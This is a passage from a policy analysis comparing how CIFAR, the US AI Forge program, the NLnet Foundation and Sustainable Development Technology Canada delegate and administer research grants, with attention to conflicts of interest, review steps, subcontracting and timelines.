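Eight of the 11 council members listed in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) came from the three national AI institutes (three from Mila, three from Vector and two from Amii in Edmonton). All of the first ten grants listed in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) went to teams with at least one researcher from these institutes. Each team also included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a researcher whom CIFAR already funds under the national AI strategy. This pattern may partly reflect the rules for the first call. If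 the call required a link to an institute, any set of judges would have chosen teams with one.

One of the ten grants went to a council member, Sheila McIlraith, for work on turning documents such as training manuals into formal rules for AI agents. She and Papernot belong to Vector, to Toronto's computer science department and to the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Her research includes safety and alignment, so she may well have deserved the grant, but CIFAR did not state in its announcement whether she left the room when the council discussed it. She is the only member of the original council among the researchers named in the first 24 projects.

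Bengio's case is less direct. He led the report that guided the first call and founded Mila, where three council members worked, and he then received one of the ten grants. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because the report covers almost the whole field and the grant was only $100,000, but a rejected applicant might reasonably ask how the council handled these ties.

CIFAR's call for the social sciences names the council and external experts as judges and gives the weight of each criterion, but it contains no rule on conflicts of interest. CIFAR may have a general policy that covers the council, as research charities commonly do, but outsiders cannot tell from the call or the award notices what the rule is or whether members followed it. ARIA, which also relies on a few people's judgement, publishes its requirement that they withdraw when they have a conflict.

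A strict rule that members withdraw from any proposal involving their own institute would be workable, but it would leave fewer judges. Only eight of the 11 members could judge a proposal from a Mila team. One of the first ten projects joined researchers from Mila and Amii, and only six members could have judged it. Specialists from abroad could fill the gaps, though recruiting them would take some extra time.

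The ministry has good reason to ask for such a rule. In 2024, Canada's auditor general found that an earlier fund the ministry had delegated had mishandled conflicts of interest. CIFAR could also publish a list of withdrawals with each set of awards, which would take little work for ten grants.

Wider eligibility also helps. The social sciences call was open to faculty at any Canadian university, and only three of the eight winning teams listed someone from a national AI institute. The fields are too different for a direct comparison with the first ten grants, but the call clearly reached people outside the institutes. The 2026 network call narrows eligibility again by requiring every team to include someone from Amii, Mila or Vector. Unless the council's membership has changed a great deal, every winning team will have a colleague among the judges.

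## AI Forge: US agencies decide, a nonprofit runs the cycle

In AI Forge, which US agencies announced in June 2026, the government judges proposals and a nonprofit administers the grants, whereas CIFAR does both. NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, developed the programme. They worked closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), a federal office that tests commercial AI models. The nonprofit, Riverside Research, does scientific and engineering work mainly for defence and intelligence agencies.

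AI Forge funds one-year university projects in AI interpretability (explaining why a model behaves as it does), AI control (keeping a model's behavior within what people intend) and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attacks). The purpose is to make AI dependable enough for military and intelligence use, but all three are also established topics in AI safety research.

### From the call to the demonstration

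The steps in the table come from GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. GovSignals is a company that runs the programme's website and software.

| Step | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | A university expresses interest in joining the AI Forge Forum | Universities |
| Call | Members receive the call for proposals | Riverside |
| Initial review | The submissions go to the Governing Council | Riverside |
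| Pitch selection | Some teams advance to Pitch Day | Governing Council |
| Notification | All teams learn whether they advanced | Riverside |
| Pitch Day | The shortlisted teams present their projects | University teams |
| Final selection | Riverside receives a list of the winners | Governing Council |
| Notification | The presenting teams learn the result | Riverside |
| Negotiation | The two sides agree on a subcontract | Riverside and the winning universities |
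| Award | The 12-month project begins | Riverside and the winning universities |
| Demonstration | The teams show their results to the Council | University teams |

Riverside has little discretion. It can presumably reject an abstract that breaks the rules, but the Council decides who reaches Pitch Day and who receives funding. This is close to the most limited form of delegation described earlier.

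It is unclear who reads the abstracts for the Council. GovSignals mentions a "technical review" but does not name the reviewers, whereas NSF normally sends each proposal to outside specialists. The amount of reading is manageable, because each university may submit only one abstract and the forum had 129 member universities in late August 2026. If all of them applied and three people each spent half an hour on every abstract, the review would take about 194 hours, or a week's work for five people. By a similar estimate, AISI spent about 800 hours on the first sift for the Alignment Project.

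Before anyone can negotiate a subcontract, Riverside sends the submissions to the Council, the Council sends back a shortlist, and after Pitch Day the Council sends the final list. Each handover could mean waiting for the Council to meet. Setting the date of Pitch Day in advance should help reduce delays, and DARPA seems to have done so for the first cycle, since applicants had to enter the date on a security form.

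### The Governing Council

Neither DARPA nor GovSignals has published the names of the Council's members. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including DARPA, NSF, US CAISI, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and US Cyber Command. The Council's members probably come from these organisations, but its size is unclear. It could be a few officials from DARPA and NSF, or it could include someone from every sponsor. A group of 13 would find it harder than a small one to meet at short notice, and its members might each push for the project most useful to their own organisation.

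The Council's membership also matters for accountability. British rules require one named senior official for each grant scheme. AI Forge has a public contact, the DARPA programme manager Matthew Marge, but it is not public whether he has a vote on the Council. GovSignals' guidance for applicants has no rule on conflicts of interest among Council members, though the call itself may have one. If a member's former colleague won a project, outsiders would not know whether that member had taken part in the decision.

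US CAISI's influence is probably greatest on the choice of challenges, the problems that applicants must address. The office has since changed its name. According to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it tests AI systems, helps develop guidelines and makes voluntary agreements with AI developers. Making grants is not among the listed tasks, so the office would need a partner such as DARPA or NSF to fund research on its priorities.

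### What the AI companies do

In January 2026, eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies at a workshop to agree on the challenges. The first list, DARPA's *AI Forge*, draws on this workshop, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and conversations with the people who wrote the plan. DARPA does not name the companies or mention any university researchers at the workshop. The people who would do the research therefore seem to have had little say in the first agenda, unlike in the Alignment Project, where AISI's own researchers wrote the questions.

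The companies' part in later decisions is less clear. NSF describes a forum of companies, universities and government that will "identify, fund and manage" the research, which could mean that companies help choose projects. GovSignals says the Governing Council makes both selection decisions. Its list of participants in late August included only government sponsors and universities, so the companies may not yet have joined.

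US policy reserves "inherently governmental" functions for federal employees. A Council of only federal employees would fit that policy. A Council with voting company representatives would be harder to defend, because a company could vote against a project that might expose a weakness in its own models. NSF kept donors out of such decisions in its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program.

Companies may at least see what universities are planning. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information about universities' research, DARPA said it would share the answers for technical review with forum members, who could later include experts from AI companies. DARPA told universities to leave out confidential information they could not share, but a list of who is working on what is still useful to a company recruiting researchers.

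DARPA offers companies more credibility in national security, influence over how people will verify future AI systems, and help from university researchers with problems that no company needs to keep to itself. In return, AI Forge aims to give researchers access to the most advanced models and the computing power to study them. This would help, since few universities can afford experiments on that scale. However, a team that depends on a company for access may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass that company.

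DARPA's intellectual property policy reduces the risk that a company could keep the results for itself. Teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use and modify it. But a software licence does not protect a team's freedom to publish criticism, so the subcontract should protect that freedom.

### Five pages and a pitch

The main part of an AI Forge application is a five-page abstract, a third of the length NSF allowed in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Applicants also submit a letter of endorsement from the university, CVs with no page limit, an estimate of staff and computing needs, a list of existing intellectual property, and security forms. Riverside accepted all of this by email in the first cycle, even though GovSignals offers software for receiving submissions.

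The published steps do not include a full written proposal. Shortlisted teams go straight to Pitch Day, although GovSignals also refers to a "Pitch and Proposal Phase", so they may have to write something more. Skipping a full proposal would save applicants and reviewers weeks. But the Council would have less to check, and a five-page abstract has little room to explain how a team will measure its results or what it will do if an experiment fails.

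Pitch Day could make up for some of this. A Council member can ask about a weak point and hear the answer immediately, and the Council can compare all the finalists on the same day. Hearing 20 teams for 20 minutes each would take less than seven hours. By contrast, the panel for the Systemic AI Safety Grants had to compare 82 proposals on paper.

A confident speaker can make a weak idea sound convincing, and the Council has no time during a pitch to check a calculation or read an earlier paper. A careful written review before Pitch Day would help, as would asking every team some of the same questions. AI Forge has not published how the Council weighs the pitch against the abstract.

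The rules on presenters could also keep useful knowledge from the Council. Only a project's leader or co-leaders may present, and only US citizens and permanent residents may hold those positions. If a doctoral student from India designed the central experiment, a professor would have to explain it to the Council. DARPA strongly encourages teams to attend in person but offers an online option, and AI Forge does not reimburse travel. Large research universities can easily cover the trip, but the cost may discourage a college with little money for travel that might not lead to funding.

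### One abstract per university

The limit of one abstract moves part of the selection from the government to the universities. If five teams at a large university want to apply, someone there must choose among them before Riverside receives anything. The Systemic AI Safety Grants avoided this by limiting applications per person instead.

DARPA's earlier request for information had also asked for a single response from each university. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office asked its researchers for contributions by 16 June 2026, six days before DARPA's deadline. Each could write up to 250 words on their achievements and 250 on their facilities, and the office did not promise to include everyone (CU Boulder, *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, 2026). The call for abstracts requires a harder choice, because a university cannot merge five competing projects as easily as it can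 combine descriptions of past work.

The rule may also keep out good proposals. Suppose ten universities each have three teams stronger than any team elsewhere. At most ten of those 30 teams can apply, and the Council never sees the rest. The administrators choosing among them may know little about AI control, so they might pick a senior professor or a group that already works with the military. The programme's time to decision doesn't measure any of these effects.

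Researchers have some ways around the limit. They can co-lead any number of abstracts from other universities, and a team that loses an internal competition can try again in the next cycle. But the abstract a university chooses can still be excluded by accident, because research teams may send their abstracts directly to Riverside, and if two arrive from the same university, only the first that meets the rules counts. The required endorsement letter should prevent this if the university signs only one.

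AI Forge also excludes many organisations that study AI safety. Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. Companies can join as subcontractors if Riverside approves, and independent nonprofits apparently can too. National laboratories and several kinds of federally supported research centre cannot take part. In late August 2026, the forum had members from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, but not from Stanford or Princeton. DARPA had told universities that could not accept shared intellectual property not to respond to its request, though Stanford and Princeton may have had other reasons not to join.

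### Security checks

Every foreign participant must submit a form justifying their involvement, complete a separate online form and upload two identity documents. This includes permanent residents, even though they can lead projects. A team with no foreign participants must return a form confirming this.

These checks could affect a lot of people, since many doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in American AI laboratories come from abroad. If 129 teams each included three foreign participants, there would be 387 people to check. AI Forge reduces the delay by letting teams name people in their abstracts before those people have approval. They need approval only before taking part in the pitch phase, so the checks can run alongside the review. DARPA could save work by checking only the shortlisted teams, but it would then have to finish between the shortlist and Pitch Day.

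Universities must protect information connected with the contract to the US government's basic standard for contractors, for example by controlling who can use the computers that hold it. They can apply while still setting up a suitable system, which keeps the competition open to newcomers. However, the government approves the final requirements only at the award stage, so a university could win and then have to wait for its IT department to meet them.

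Projects that use sensitive data about people may also need an agreement with whoever holds the data. AI Forge expects teams to deal with this during the pitch and proposal phase. The work must also qualify as fundamental research, which in US policy generally means research whose results scientists can publish and share. This should spare most teams the much heavier rules for classified projects.

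### Paying universities through subcontracts

At NSF, a federal grants officer has to commit the money for each award. In AI Forge, Riverside instead agrees a subcontract with each winning university. Usually in this kind of arrangement, the government signs one main agreement with a prime contractor, which hires subcontractors for parts of the work. The government requires the prime contractor to include certain terms, called flow-down clauses, in every subcontract. These typically cover matters such as security, audits and the right to use the results.

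Subcontracting can save time because a federal official negotiates only once, with Riverside, instead of with every university. Riverside can also assign more staff to contracts when a group of projects is about to start. But each university has to deal with another organisation, and Riverside usually cannot change clauses the government requires. If a university's lawyers object to one, Riverside may have to ask the government and wait for an answer.

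The chain becomes longer when universities work together. Suppose Riverside gives one university $1.5 million, and that university passes $300,000 to a partner. The partner needs its own subcontract with the relevant government clauses, and Riverside has to review and approve the arrangement. If the partner's lawyers object to a limit on publication, the question might have to go through the lead university and Riverside before it reaches anyone who can settle it. GovSignals advises teams to have their subcontracting procedures ready before they're needed because the schedule is fast.

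DARPA evidently expected this part to be difficult. In June 2026 it asked every university whether it had ever signed a subcontract with government clauses within 30 days of final selection. It asked those that had not which terms usually caused delay, giving intellectual property and publication restrictions as examples. The question suggests that AI Forge is aiming for about 30 days, though DARPA has not announced a target or published the answers.

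Asking before the first call was a sensible way to find problems early. DARPA also asked each university for a contracts contact and for any agreements it had already negotiated with defence companies. Negotiation still seems to happen only after final selection. Riverside could save time by sending a standard subcontract to all shortlisted teams, so their lawyers could read it while the researchers prepared for Pitch Day. ARIA and AISI do not negotiate their standard terms.

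Neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have published its agreement with Riverside, so it is unclear what Riverside charges, how quickly it must pay universities, or what happens if it performs badly. Riverside's fee may come out of the same budget as the research. If Riverside pays slowly, a university may have to cover salaries while it waits for money that the government has already paid to Riverside.

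### How much a project gets

In June 2026, DARPA expected to spend between $750,000 and $3 million on each project, or possibly more. GovSignals gives the limit for the first cycle as $1.5 million per project. This includes staff, travel, subcontractors and overheads, so a university that adds 50% to its direct costs for overheads would have $1 million for direct costs. DARPA and NSF have not explained why the limit is below $3 million. They may have wanted to fund more teams, or to start cautiously because the procedures were untested.

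The $1.5 million limit excludes cloud computing. Applicants separately list and justify the computing power or model access they need, with no fixed maximum. A project's total value could therefore be well above the limit, especially for work on large models. Keeping this cost separate also makes sense for the budget, because a company could provide access to its models without sending the university any money.

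NSF also offered up to $1.5 million through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but over as long as four years. An AI Forge team with the maximum award has to spend the same amount in one year. The shorter period should produce results sooner, but it favours laboratories that already have staff, as the Systemic AI Safety Grants do. The project leader must also spend at least 20% of their working time on the project throughout the year, which may require the university to find someone else to teach their courses.

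The programme's total budget is uncertain. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a US defence department statement reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a cooperation agreement between the department and NSF. By October 2026 the agreement covered several areas of joint interest, including AI Forge, which the statement lists at $40 million. The statement does not give the number of years this covers or each agency's share. If all the money went to projects at the first cycle's limit, it would pay for 26 of them. DARPA expects "several" awards a year, so $40 million could last for a few years even after paying Riverside and GovSignals.

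### A new agenda every six months

AI Forge plans a call about every six months, and NSF says the agencies will revisit the challenges just as often. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete grows about 2.8-fold in six months at the four-month doubling time used earlier. NSF used the same text for both Safe Learning-Enabled Systems deadlines, which were almost eight months apart, but AI Forge should be able to correct an outdated question before the next group of teams applies.

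The agencies have already made one revision on time. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* showed a second list by late November 2026, less than six months after the first. The second list has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth research area, AI assurance, which concerns how people can justify trusting a system. The two assurance challenges closely resemble two from the first list, so the agencies seem to have reorganised and narrowed the agenda more than they changed its direction.

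Frequent changes to the list of challenges are hard on applicants. A rejected team can revise its idea and reapply only if the idea fits the new challenges. A team whose subject disappears from the list has wasted its preparation, and its university has lost its one place in that cycle. The Council and its reviewers also have to find time for two competitions a year while monitoring projects from earlier rounds.

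The agencies will have little evidence from AI Forge when they make the early revisions to the list. If the calls keep to the six-month schedule, two more will open before the first 12-month projects end. The agencies will have to rely on new AI models, outside research and conversations with companies. They could learn more by briefly reviewing each project after six months, in time for the next list. GovSignals mentions a demonstration of results to the Council but no such review.

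### What has happened so far

| Event | Date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| White House called for the programme | July 2025 | Record |
| Workshop with AI companies | January 2026 | Record |
| Programme, challenges and request for information published | 1 June 2026 | Record |
| Universities' answers due | 22 June 2026 | Published deadline |
| First call closed | By 27 August 2026 | Inferred |
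| Schedule for the next cycle | 23 October 2026 | Plan |
| Second list of challenges online | By 25 November 2026 | Inferred |
| Pitch Day and first awards | No dates found | None |

DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), promised that a nonprofit would have the forum running that summer. The exact dates of the first call do not seem to be public, but GovSignals' *AI Forge* listed it as closed by 27 August. AI Forge therefore took at most 87 days from its announcement to the end of its first call. CIFAR took 107 days from the launch of the Canadian institute, and AISI took 188 for the Systemic AI Safety Grants.

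This quick start followed more than ten months of preparation between the White House's plan and the June announcement, including at least four months between the workshop and the publication of the challenges. As with the other programmes, most of the known delay came before researchers could apply.

There is much less evidence about the rest of the cycle. GovSignals showed no active projects in late August, which is unsurprising so soon after the call. By late November, at least 90 days after the call closed, no winners appeared to have been made public. The Council may have chosen them without announcing them, perhaps because Riverside was still negotiating the subcontracts. GovSignals' website also still listed 23 October as the release date for the next cycle's schedule a month after that date had passed, although this may only mean that nobody had updated the page.

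AI Forge is therefore designed to choose and pay for projects quickly, but it has not yet shown that it can. Its agencies have not published a target for time to decision, although ARIA and AISI have. The faster of the two NSF awards with known dates started 189 days after its deadline. To match that, AI Forge's first projects would have to start by 4 March 2027, or earlier if the call closed before 27 August.

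## NLnet: a small Dutch foundation giving out European Union money

The AI safety programmes described so far have completed only a few rounds each, whereas the NLnet Foundation in Amsterdam has run calls for proposals every two months since 2007, with one recent break. It funds open internet technology, such as encryption tools, web browsers and chip designs. Michiel Leenaars, NLnet's director of strategy, says in *Any dependency is a bad thing*, an interview with the news site netzpolitik.org, that a "tiny team" distributes around €15 million a year and has funded more than 1,450 projects in about 80 countries.

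Most of that money comes from the European Commission's Next Generation Internet programme (NGI). The Commission sets the priorities, and NLnet implements them. NLnet leads NGI Zero, a group of non-profits whose other members help the funded projects with matters such as security and licensing.

### How the money reaches a programmer

In cascade funding, officially called "financial support to third parties", the EU gives money to an intermediary, which passes it on as small grants. The Commission publishes a call describing what it wants, groups of organisations compete, and the winners sign a grant agreement. EU financial rules require this agreement to set the conditions for passing the money on, including who can receive it and the maximum for each recipient. That maximum is normally €60,000, but it can be higher if the programme's aims require it.

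NLnet allows larger grants to recipients who have proved themselves. NLnet's *NGI Zero Core Guide for Applicants*, which covers a fund that ran from 2023 to 2025, limited a first grant to €50,000. Anyone who wanted more had to finish a smaller project first, and nobody could receive over €500,000 in total. The *Restack Guide for Applicants*, for the current fund, keeps both limits and adds one of €150,000 per proposal. Because first grants are small, NLnet can be less certain about a team when it first chooses it, much as ARIA can because it has the option to stop projects early.

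The guides give the Commission no part in choosing projects, so this is the fullest of the forms of delegation described earlier. The Commission influences the agenda mainly through its calls. *Open Internet Stack Support for Scale (CSA)*, a call text in the EU's research database CORDIS, asks applicants to plan security audits and a catalogue of open-source software. NLnet adapts its proposals to such priorities but keeps some independence. For example, Restack's official objective on CORDIS promises to support the Commission's plans for telecom networks, but also warns that a law the Commission is planning could endanger net neutrality, the principle that networks treat all traffic alike.

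NLnet is accountable to the Commission for the money and would normally have to repay anything it spent outside the rules. But the person doing the work carries much of the risk that a project will fail, because NLnet pays only after each milestone. If a developer with a €40,000 grant and four equal milestones gives up halfway through the third, NLnet will have paid €20,000 for the two finished milestones. It keeps the other €20,000, and the developer gets nothing for the half-finished work.

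### One round, step by step

The application form should take less than an hour to fill in, according to NLnet's *Frequently Asked (and/or Anticipated) Questions*. Individuals can apply without an employer or a company, and can use a pseudonym until NLnet selects them. Staff do not discuss eligibility with people before they apply, because private conversations would be unfair to other applicants and take too much time. NLnet's *Apply for funding before November 3rd 2026* (2026) states that work mostly generated by large language models is not eligible.

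Staff first remove proposals that break the rules of the call. They score the rest out of seven, with 30% of the weight on technical quality, 40% on relevance and impact, and 30% on value for money. A proposal must score above 5 to continue. One that gets 6 for technical quality, 5 for relevance and impact, and 4 for value for money scores exactly 5, so it fails.

Staff then send questions to the remaining applicants, such as how a project differs from existing ones or why an hourly rate is so high. They also check the applicants' claims, if necessary with outside experts. This stage typically took three weeks in NGI Zero Core. Applicants who need longer may move to the next call. Staff score the revised plan but keep the original score if it was higher. They rank the projects and fund them in order, as far as quality and the budget allow.

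An unpaid committee of outside experts reviews NLnet's selection. At least two members check that each project is eligible and that its budget is frugal. They can send a project back to the next call, but they do not compare it with the others. The committee is therefore a weaker check on NLnet's judgement than an expert panel would be, but it takes far less of the experts' time.

Finally, NLnet and the recipient sign a memorandum of understanding that sets the amount. The recipient requests payment after completing each milestone. Under NLnet's policy on amendments, staff can approve minor changes without going back to the committee, such as adding a new team member, or adding similar tasks to a first project if the total stays below €60,000.

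### Frequent calls, slow decisions

The Commons Fund, NLnet's largest NGI fund, had €21.6 million for grants, according to NLnet's *NGI0 Commons Fund Aims to Reclaim Public Nature of the Internet* (2024). The table shows four of its 13 calls.

| Deadline | Results announced | Days between | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2025 | 27 November 2025 | 179 | 45 |
| 1 August 2025 | 2 March 2026 | 213 | 44 |
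| 1 October 2025 | 9 April 2026 | 190 | 57 |
| 1 February 2026 | 8 August 2026 | 188 | 60 |

The first three rows come from NLnet's *Grants for 45 Projects Working on Shared Digital Infrastructure* (2025), *44 Digital Commons Projects Selected for NGI Zero Grants* (2026) and *57 Projects Receive NGI Zero Grants to Fix the Internet* (2026). For the last of these, NLnet chose the 60 projects from 599 proposals, a success rate of 10%.

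NLnet tells applicants the result before announcing it, so the time to decision is shorter than these intervals. On 8 August 2026, NLnet was still evaluating two later calls, the earlier of which had closed 129 days before. A final decision therefore seems to take between four and seven months, although applicants who fail the first scoring hear sooner. By comparison, ARIA planned to decide on its cybersecurity call in 30 days.

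Frequent deadlines make up for some of this. Someone with a new idea waits on average about one month for NLnet's next deadline, compared with six months for a funder that holds one call a year. If NLnet then takes 188 days to decide, the total is about 218 days. To match that, the other funder would have to decide in about 36 days. Applicants can also plan around a regular timetable, which they could not do when AISI promised later rounds and then didn't hold them.

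Applying to NLnet takes little effort, which makes more work for its staff. According to NLnet's *Transitioning from NGI to Open Internet Stack* (2026), the foundation received more than 10,000 applications over the lifetime of NGI, including over 2,500 in the first five months of 2026. If two people each spent half an hour on a first reading of each application, those 2,500 would have occupied three people full-time for the five months. Staff would still have had to question applicants, draw up agreements and check milestones for hundreds of running projects.

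Leenaars described the years of continuous calls as "somewhat of a demolition run" in *Michiel Leenaars unpacks the Next Generation Internet Zero transition*, published by APC, one of NLnet's partners. NLnet has since moved its deadlines from even to odd months, partly because summer deadlines put too much strain on its staff (NLnet, 2026).

### What it costs to run

The Commission paid €11.0 million for NGI Zero Core, based on CORDIS's figures for each organisation. Of this, €9.6 million, or 87%, was for grants. NLnet's eight partners received almost €1 million. That leaves NLnet about €0.4 million, or 4% of the value of the grants, to run the fund for three years.

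A new organisation should not expect to manage on so little, because NLnet had procedures from earlier programmes and could probably share staff among several funds. The Commons Fund may be a better guide. CORDIS's *Create, mature and grow internet commons* lists €23.7 million for NLnet, which exceeds the grants by €2.1 million, or about 10% of their value. Both figures leave out the review committee's unpaid work.

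The grants are small. NLnet had awarded 494 from the Commons Fund by August 2026, with two calls still to come. If each call funds 60 projects, the average grant will be about €35,000. NLnet expected the NGI Zero Core money to pay for 150,000 to 300,000 hours of work, or roughly €32 to €64 an hour.

### When the main payer changes its plans

NLnet also receives money from the Dutch and French governments, a security company and private donors, but it could not easily replace the Commission's contribution. In July 2024, free-software organisations protested in an open letter that draft EU research plans for 2025 left out NGI. The Commission later replaced NGI with a new programme, the Open Internet Stack.

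Poor results do not seem to have been the reason. According to netzpolitik.org's *The EU Commission’s vague plans for open source*, Thibault Kleiner, a Commission director, called NGI's work a big success at the programme's annual event. But he complained, "We do the work, but we don't monetise it." He wanted software that people would see as a credible alternative to large technology companies' products.

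Kleiner's praise is fairly credible because he was explaining why the programme had to change, but he is still an official judging his own institution's programme. Comparing funded projects with similar ones that NLnet narrowly rejected would provide much better evidence, and NLnet is unusually well placed to supply the data because it has thousands of scored applications.

In January 2026, NLnet (2026) announced that the Commission had selected it for three projects in the new programme: Restack, worth €10 million, and two narrower ones. Restack has €7 million for grants, less than a third of what the Commons Fund had. Grants make up 70% of its budget, compared with 87% in NGI Zero Core, partly because the partners will spend more effort on making the separate pieces of software work together. In a message to its partners, NLnet (2026) reported that a Commission head of unit and her deputy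 had joined a call about the project and had high expectations of it.

The change also interrupted the calls for proposals. NLnet's *NGI Zero Commons Fund* closed to applications on 1 June 2026, and NLnet then paused most of its funding to review the past decade and prepare for the new programme. Only two specialised funds, for a payment system and a hosting platform, stayed open. NLnet's *Restack* gives 3 November as the first deadline for the new fund, so most applicants had to wait 155 days between deadlines instead of about 60.

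At 60 grants of €35,000 per round, Restack's €7 million would last just over three rounds, and NLnet expects to have allocated it all by early 2027. Leenaars warned in 2026 that the EU had no new budget for this work in 2027 and that the next opportunity would be its long-term budget starting in 2028.

More European money is going to open-source software in general. The Commission estimated in its June 2026 strategy that the field needs about €2 billion in public and private investment over seven years, according to TechRadar's *Digital sovereignty has become Europe's top priority*. Alliancy's *L'open source européen s'unit au sein de la coalition SuperStack* (2026) reports that the Commission will give €32 million over three years, from January 2027, to a coalition of more than 70 organisations. NLnet belongs to one of the coalition's four groups. But the coalition mainly aims to develop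 products that can compete with those of large companies, so it is a poor substitute for a general fund that lets anyone propose an idea.

When a government delegates its grants, the intermediary and the government need protection from each other. If the Commission had agreed in advance that, if it ended NGI, it would pay for two more years of calls, NLnet could have kept its timetable while looking for other money. CIFAR's agreement with the Canadian government, which runs until 2029, is closer to this.

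### What would work for AI safety research

Paying by milestone works well for software because someone can download the code, run the tests and see whether the promised feature exists. A research result is harder to check. A team testing whether a monitoring system can detect deception by an AI model may do careful work and find that the system cannot. If the last payment depended on a working detector, the team would have a reason to choose easy tests or exaggerate its results.

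A research funder could instead pay for completing the planned experiments and publishing the data and code, whatever the results, so that researchers don't lose funding for honestly reporting negative ones. The funder would still need a specialist to judge whether the experiments were any good. NLnet's method fits best where the product is software, such as tools for testing AI models or the verification tools that ARIA funds.

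Paying afterwards also delays the funder's spending. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, NLnet told the Commission that 95 Commons Fund projects had started, but spending was behind because most were still working towards their milestones. The fund had 42 months, so this did little harm. A British department that had to spend its money by the end of March would find the delay much harder to manage. Recipients also need savings to live on until the first payment, though NLnet shortens the wait by letting them divide the work into small milestones.

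The small size of NLnet's grants is another limit. A first grant of €50,000 could pay an independent researcher for several months, which would help people whom UKRI's rules kept out of the Systemic AI Safety Grants. It would rarely pay for a university team or for experiments on large models. A public funder could reserve part of its budget for such grants and, like NLnet, let successful recipients apply for larger ones.

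NLnet's conflict-of-interest rules would be the hardest to copy. Its partner organisations and their paid staff cannot apply, nor can review committee members or their relatives, co-workers or employers. In Canada, the same rule would have barred all three national AI institutes from CIFAR's first call, because each had members on the Research Council. NLnet can be this strict because its own staff score the proposals, so its committee members do not have to be leading specialists in each subject. An AI safety fund could do the same only if it had enough technical staff to judge the proposals.

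## Sustainable Development Technology Canada: a delegated fund that failed its audit

Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), a foundation that gave federal money to clean-technology companies, let its directors have ties to those companies and relied on the directors to stay out of the related funding decisions. In 2024, Canada's auditor general found many cases in which directors had apparently taken part in those decisions. NLnet, by contrast, bars its reviewers and their employers from applying for its grants.

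Parliament created SDTC in 2001 as a non-profit at arm's length from the government. The government committed $2.1 billion to it (in Canadian dollars, like all the sums below) through nine contribution agreements, the kind of contract that now funds CIFAR's AI safety programme. The agreements defined which projects qualified, mainly those developing or demonstrating new technology not yet on the market. SDTC chose the projects and paid the companies. The industry ministry, which also oversees CIFAR's agreement, had to check that SDTC kept to the terms.

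### Projects that did not qualify

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Sustainable Development Technology Canada* (2024) covers the period from 1 March 2017 to 31 December 2023, during which SDTC's board approved $856 million for 420 projects. Of this, $836 million went to 226 projects in three streams: Start-up, Scale-up (for more advanced companies) and Ecosystem (for partners and networks). The other 194 projects received small Seed grants.

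The auditors examined 58 of the 226 larger projects and found ten ineligible. SDTC had approved $59 million for these ten and paid out $51 million. Two were clearly ineligible because they did not support a new technology. For the other eight, SDTC's documents did not show that the project qualified. Some of SDTC's outside reviewers had raised the same doubts.

The auditors found that 10 of the 58 projects they examined (17%) were ineligible, but this rate overstates the problem across the whole fund because 16 of the 58 had been named in allegations to the ministry. Six of those 16 were ineligible, compared with four of the 42 that the auditors picked as a representative sample. From this sample, they estimated that about 16 of the 168 Start-up and Scale-up projects they had not examined were also ineligible.

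SDTC took time over its reviews. It told the auditors that its staff spent about 200 hours on each proposal and outside reviewers another 36. At that rate, ten proposals would take as many staff hours as AISI may have needed for the whole first round of the Alignment Project, although SDTC's awards in these streams were large, averaging $3.7 million. The problem was that staff had no clear guidance on when a project met the contract's criteria. According to the auditor general, SDTC did not give the criteria to its outside reviewers either, though SDTC says its review templates included them.

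SDTC only partly agreed that it should reassess its past awards. It argued that the projects qualified and that its written records had not captured the reviewing directors' full discussion. That may be true of some projects, but a ministry that did not attend those discussions can check only the written records, so incomplete records are a serious fault in a delegated fund.

### How directors declared their interests

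SDTC had 15 voting directors. The federal cabinet appointed seven, including the chair, and SDTC's members appointed the other eight. SDTC was supposed to have 15 members, representing the public, businesses and non-profits in the field. By 2020 only two were left, and one of them was SDTC's outside lawyer. The remaining members then appointed five directors, although SDTC's rules required at least five members to be present for a decision.

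The law also required the board to represent people who develop clean technology, so conflicts of interest were bound to arise. The *Verschuren Report*, from the Office of the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner, describes how SDTC handled them. Several weeks before a meeting, staff emailed the directors a list of projects. Directors replied with any conflicts and received full documents only for the other projects. At the meeting, a director with a conflict was supposed to leave the room during the discussion and vote.

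Recusal usually worked when the board considered projects one at a time. Annette Verschuren, who became chair in 2019, left the room 14 times over 11 meetings. The auditors counted 96 correct recusals across all directors.

But the auditors also found 90 cases, connected with almost $76 million in funding, in which SDTC's records showed that conflict-of-interest rules had not been followed. In 63 cases, involving $11.9 million, directors voted on pandemic relief payments despite having earlier declared conflicts. In 25 more, directors took part in decisions on individual awards. In the last two, an outside reviewer assessed projects while working on another project that had applied for funding. The award and reviewer cases account for the other $64 million.

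SDTC relied on directors to declare their conflicts before each meeting, and its staff did not check these declarations against earlier ones. It had no register of directors' conflicts until 2022, and the register did not always match the minutes. SDTC replied that some conflicts had ended, so an up-to-date register would have removed at least 41 of the 90 cases, which would still leave up to 49. The auditors could not tell whether the board would have decided differently if these directors had left the room.

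The rules were also weaker for directors than for staff. Employees could not invest in an SDTC-funded company until five years after its project ended. Directors only had to avoid trading a funded company's shares until three business days after SDTC announced the award. According to SDTC's records, directors had investments in seven funded companies.

### Awards that skipped the normal assessment

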